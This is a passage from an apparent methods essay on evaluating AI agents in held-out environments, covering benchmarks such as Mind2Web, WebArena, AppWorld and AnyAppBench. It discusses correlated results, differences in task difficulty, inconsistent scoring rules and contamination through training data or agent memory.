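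Kim and colleagues' method also lost 5.5 points between validation and test in familiar rooms, where ABP gained slightly. The look of unfamiliar rooms can't explain that loss, so it may not explain the whole drop in new rooms either. Kim and colleagues recommend ranking methods by their average over several training runs, which would reduce the effect of luck but wouldn't make up for having too few rooms.

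### Held-out instances that are harder from the start

A small held-out set may also differ in difficulty by chance. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics*, from November 2026, describes a case in unusual detail. Coding agents wrote programs to control a simulated robot and revised them after seeing the results. Each of the five tasks had four training, five validation and ten held-out instances, all drawn from the same ranges. With so few draws, some parts of the ranges appeared only in the held-out set.

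In one task, the robot has to move syringes from a tray into a disposal box. On four of the ten held-out layouts, the tray was further to one side than in any training or validation layout. The agents' initial programs placed the first syringe 31 percentage points less often on these layouts than on the other six. The agents wrote these programs before receiving any feedback, so a lack of similar training examples can't easily explain the gap. The four layouts were probably harder. Feedback narrowed the gap to 18 points, and someone who looked only at the final programs might have mistaken the remaining gap for a failure to generalise.

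Instances outside the training range aren't always harder. In a gear-fitting task, success improved the most on boards with a 24-tooth gear, even though no training board had one. Final scores were lowest on boards with a 16-tooth gear, which were missing from the validation set used to select the final program.

The ten held-out instances often gave little more information than one. In a task that involved inserting a USB-C plug, 84% of the final programs solved either all ten instances or none. The correlation between a program's results on different instances was therefore close to 1, and testing on more layouts would mostly have repeated the same result. The researchers needed more programs to learn how often an agent writes one that works.

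### Mind2Web and websites as environments

For an agent that uses the web, the base environment is a website. *GTA* (2026), which generates tasks for web agents, found that two agents had moderate success on musicbrainz.org and cvshealth.com but did much worse on underarmour.com. Tasks on the same site are therefore likely to be correlated, like episodes in the same house.

The 2023 benchmark Mind2Web covers 137 websites in 31 domains and has three tests. The table uses the task and step counts that *Bel* (2026) gives for the version with screenshots.

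| Test | What is new | Tasks | Steps | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-task | The task, on a familiar website | 177 | 1,339 | 7.6 |
| Cross-website | The website, in a familiar domain | 142 | 1,019 | 7.2 |
| Cross-domain | The whole domain | 694 | 4,060 | 5.9 |

An agent completes a task only if it gets every recorded step right. The cross-domain test has the least familiar websites but also the shortest tasks. An agent that gets 80% of steps right, independently of one another, would complete about 27% of tasks of average length in that test, compared with about 19% in the cross-task test. An agent with similar task success on both might therefore still be worse at handling new domains, so step success is the fairer comparison.

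*SKILL.nb* (June 2026), which presents a system that reuses workflows, reported that success at completing whole tasks remained low for every method it compared. Its system had the best results on new websites and new domains by all four measures, but on familiar websites its task success was about the same as that of a rival, ReasoningBank. A comparison restricted to familiar websites would have missed most of the system's advantage.

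*Bel*, a method for choosing between an agent's possible actions, raised step success on all three tests for every agent in the comparison. The significance tests resampled whole tasks, which accounts for correlation between steps in the same task but not between tasks on the same website. Resampling websites would be more appropriate for a claim about new websites.

Recent Mind2Web scores are hard to compare between papers because the papers use different scoring rules. In 372 of the 6,418 steps, the correct button or link can't be shown to the model. *Bel* counts these steps as failures, while *Why Generate a Click?* (2026) excludes them from some of its results. *Beyond Domains* (2026) instead uses GPT-4.1 to judge whether the agent completed the task, which agrees with human judgments about 85% of the time.

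WebArena, another benchmark for web agents, has 812 tasks but only six websites. A score of 50% has a margin of error of 3.4 points if the tasks are treated as independent. With a correlation of 0.1 between tasks on the same website, the margin for a claim about other websites would be about 13 points, and six websites are too few to estimate even that margin reliably.

### New apps or harder tasks

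AppWorld tests agents on everyday tasks in nine simulated apps, including email, shopping and music. Each of its 250 scenarios is a template with three versions, such as buying shirts of different colours and sizes. According to *HyperAgent* (2026), the normal test has 168 tasks from 56 scenarios, and the challenge test has 417 tasks from 139 scenarios. No scenario appears in both training and testing, so an agent can't score well just by having practised on another version of the same task.

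AppWorld reports the share of individual tasks an agent completes and the share of scenarios in which it completes all three versions of the task. Together, these scores show how strongly results on the versions are correlated. An agent that completes 60% of tasks would complete about 22% of scenarios if results on the versions were independent, and 60% if it always passed or failed all three together. If it always passed or failed them together, the 168 normal tasks would still be worth 56 independent ones, because each scenario has only three versions.

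The challenge test may include apps that don't appear in training, but its tasks are also more complex. *TabAgent* counted how many apps and functions the tasks involve.

| Average per task, with maximum in brackets | Normal test | Challenge test |
|---|---|---|
| Apps | 1.5 (3) | 2.0 (6) |
| Different functions | 8.2 (17) | 10.5 (26) |
| Function calls | 42.5 (244) | 46.8 (649) |

An agent that scores lower on the challenge test may therefore have trouble with new apps, longer tasks or both. An analyst could separate these effects by taking challenge tasks that involve similar numbers of functions and comparing those with new apps to those without. But there are only nine apps, so the result would still depend on a few new ones.

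*Same Tasks, Different Apps* (2026) better isolates the effect of the app by using a paired design. Its benchmark, AnyAppBench, changes the app while keeping the user's goal, the starting data and the condition for success the same. Its 100 task templates and 52 apps combine into 520 task-app pairs that people can solve using the same actions as the agent. The same goal may still take more steps in one app than in another, so a difference in scores can reflect a less convenient app as well as an unfamiliar one.

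### Different names for similar environments

The number of environments also depends on what a designer counts as a different environment. In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) built a test for programs that check whether an agent's actions break a company's rules. They grouped simulated applications whose names matched once the number at the end was removed. The "in-domain" test used 187 new applications from groups that appeared in the training material, and the "out-of-domain" test used 67 applications from 62 groups that did not.

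Shang and colleagues caution that different names don't guarantee different domains. This rule would put applications called "hotel_booking_1" and "room_reservation_1" in separate groups even if they did almost the same thing. Both tests also use the same family of simulated environments and the same rule templates. A good out-of-domain score therefore supports a claim about new applications of this kind, but not about new types of rules or a real company's software.

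The clustering of episodes within applications mattered little for one of their main comparisons. When they resampled whole applications instead of individual episodes, the 95% interval for the difference between two versions of their program widened only from 2.8 to 3.0 points. The comparison was paired, and the 535 relevant episodes came from 171 applications, so no single application had much influence.

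### What "held out" means for models trained on the web

Mind2Web's cross-website test uses websites that are left out of the benchmark's training set. But those websites, or descriptions of how to use them, may still be among the public web pages a language model was trained on.

Agents can also become familiar with test environments after training. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) studies agents that store lessons from earlier attempts. In its main Mind2Web experiment, the agent built its memory and was tested on tasks from the same subset. The paper warns that names such as "Cross-Domain" don't mean that the test tasks were absent from the agent's memory. A designer needs to withhold test environments from such an agent's memory as well as from its training.

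Public code raises the same problem. A bug report written last month may be new to a model whose training data included the repository's file names, tests and conventions. The instance is then new, but the base environment is familiar. As with the hospital robot, the score is fair for work on the same repository but may be too high for a company whose code has never been public.

Researchers can test a model's familiarity with a repository by giving it a bug report without the code and asking which file needs changing. If it answers correctly much more often for well-known repositories than for private ones with equally informative reports, it has probably memorised how the well-known ones are organised. The test doesn't measure how much this helps the model fix bugs, since an agent with access to the code can usually search for the right file.

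Comparing models with different training cutoffs would help measure that benefit. Suppose an older model solves 40% of tasks in repositories published before both cutoffs, and a newer model solves 50%. In repositories published between the two cutoffs, the older model solves 30% and the newer model solves 50%. The newer model's lead has grown from 10 to 20 points, which could be because it is familiar with the later repositories or because it is particularly strong on harder tasks. If the lead returns to 10 points in repositories that were published after both cutoffs and are as hard as the second group, familiarity is the better explanation.

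A recently published repository may be a copy of an older project or follow the standard layout of a popular framework, so designers need to compare the code as well as the dates before counting it as a new environment.
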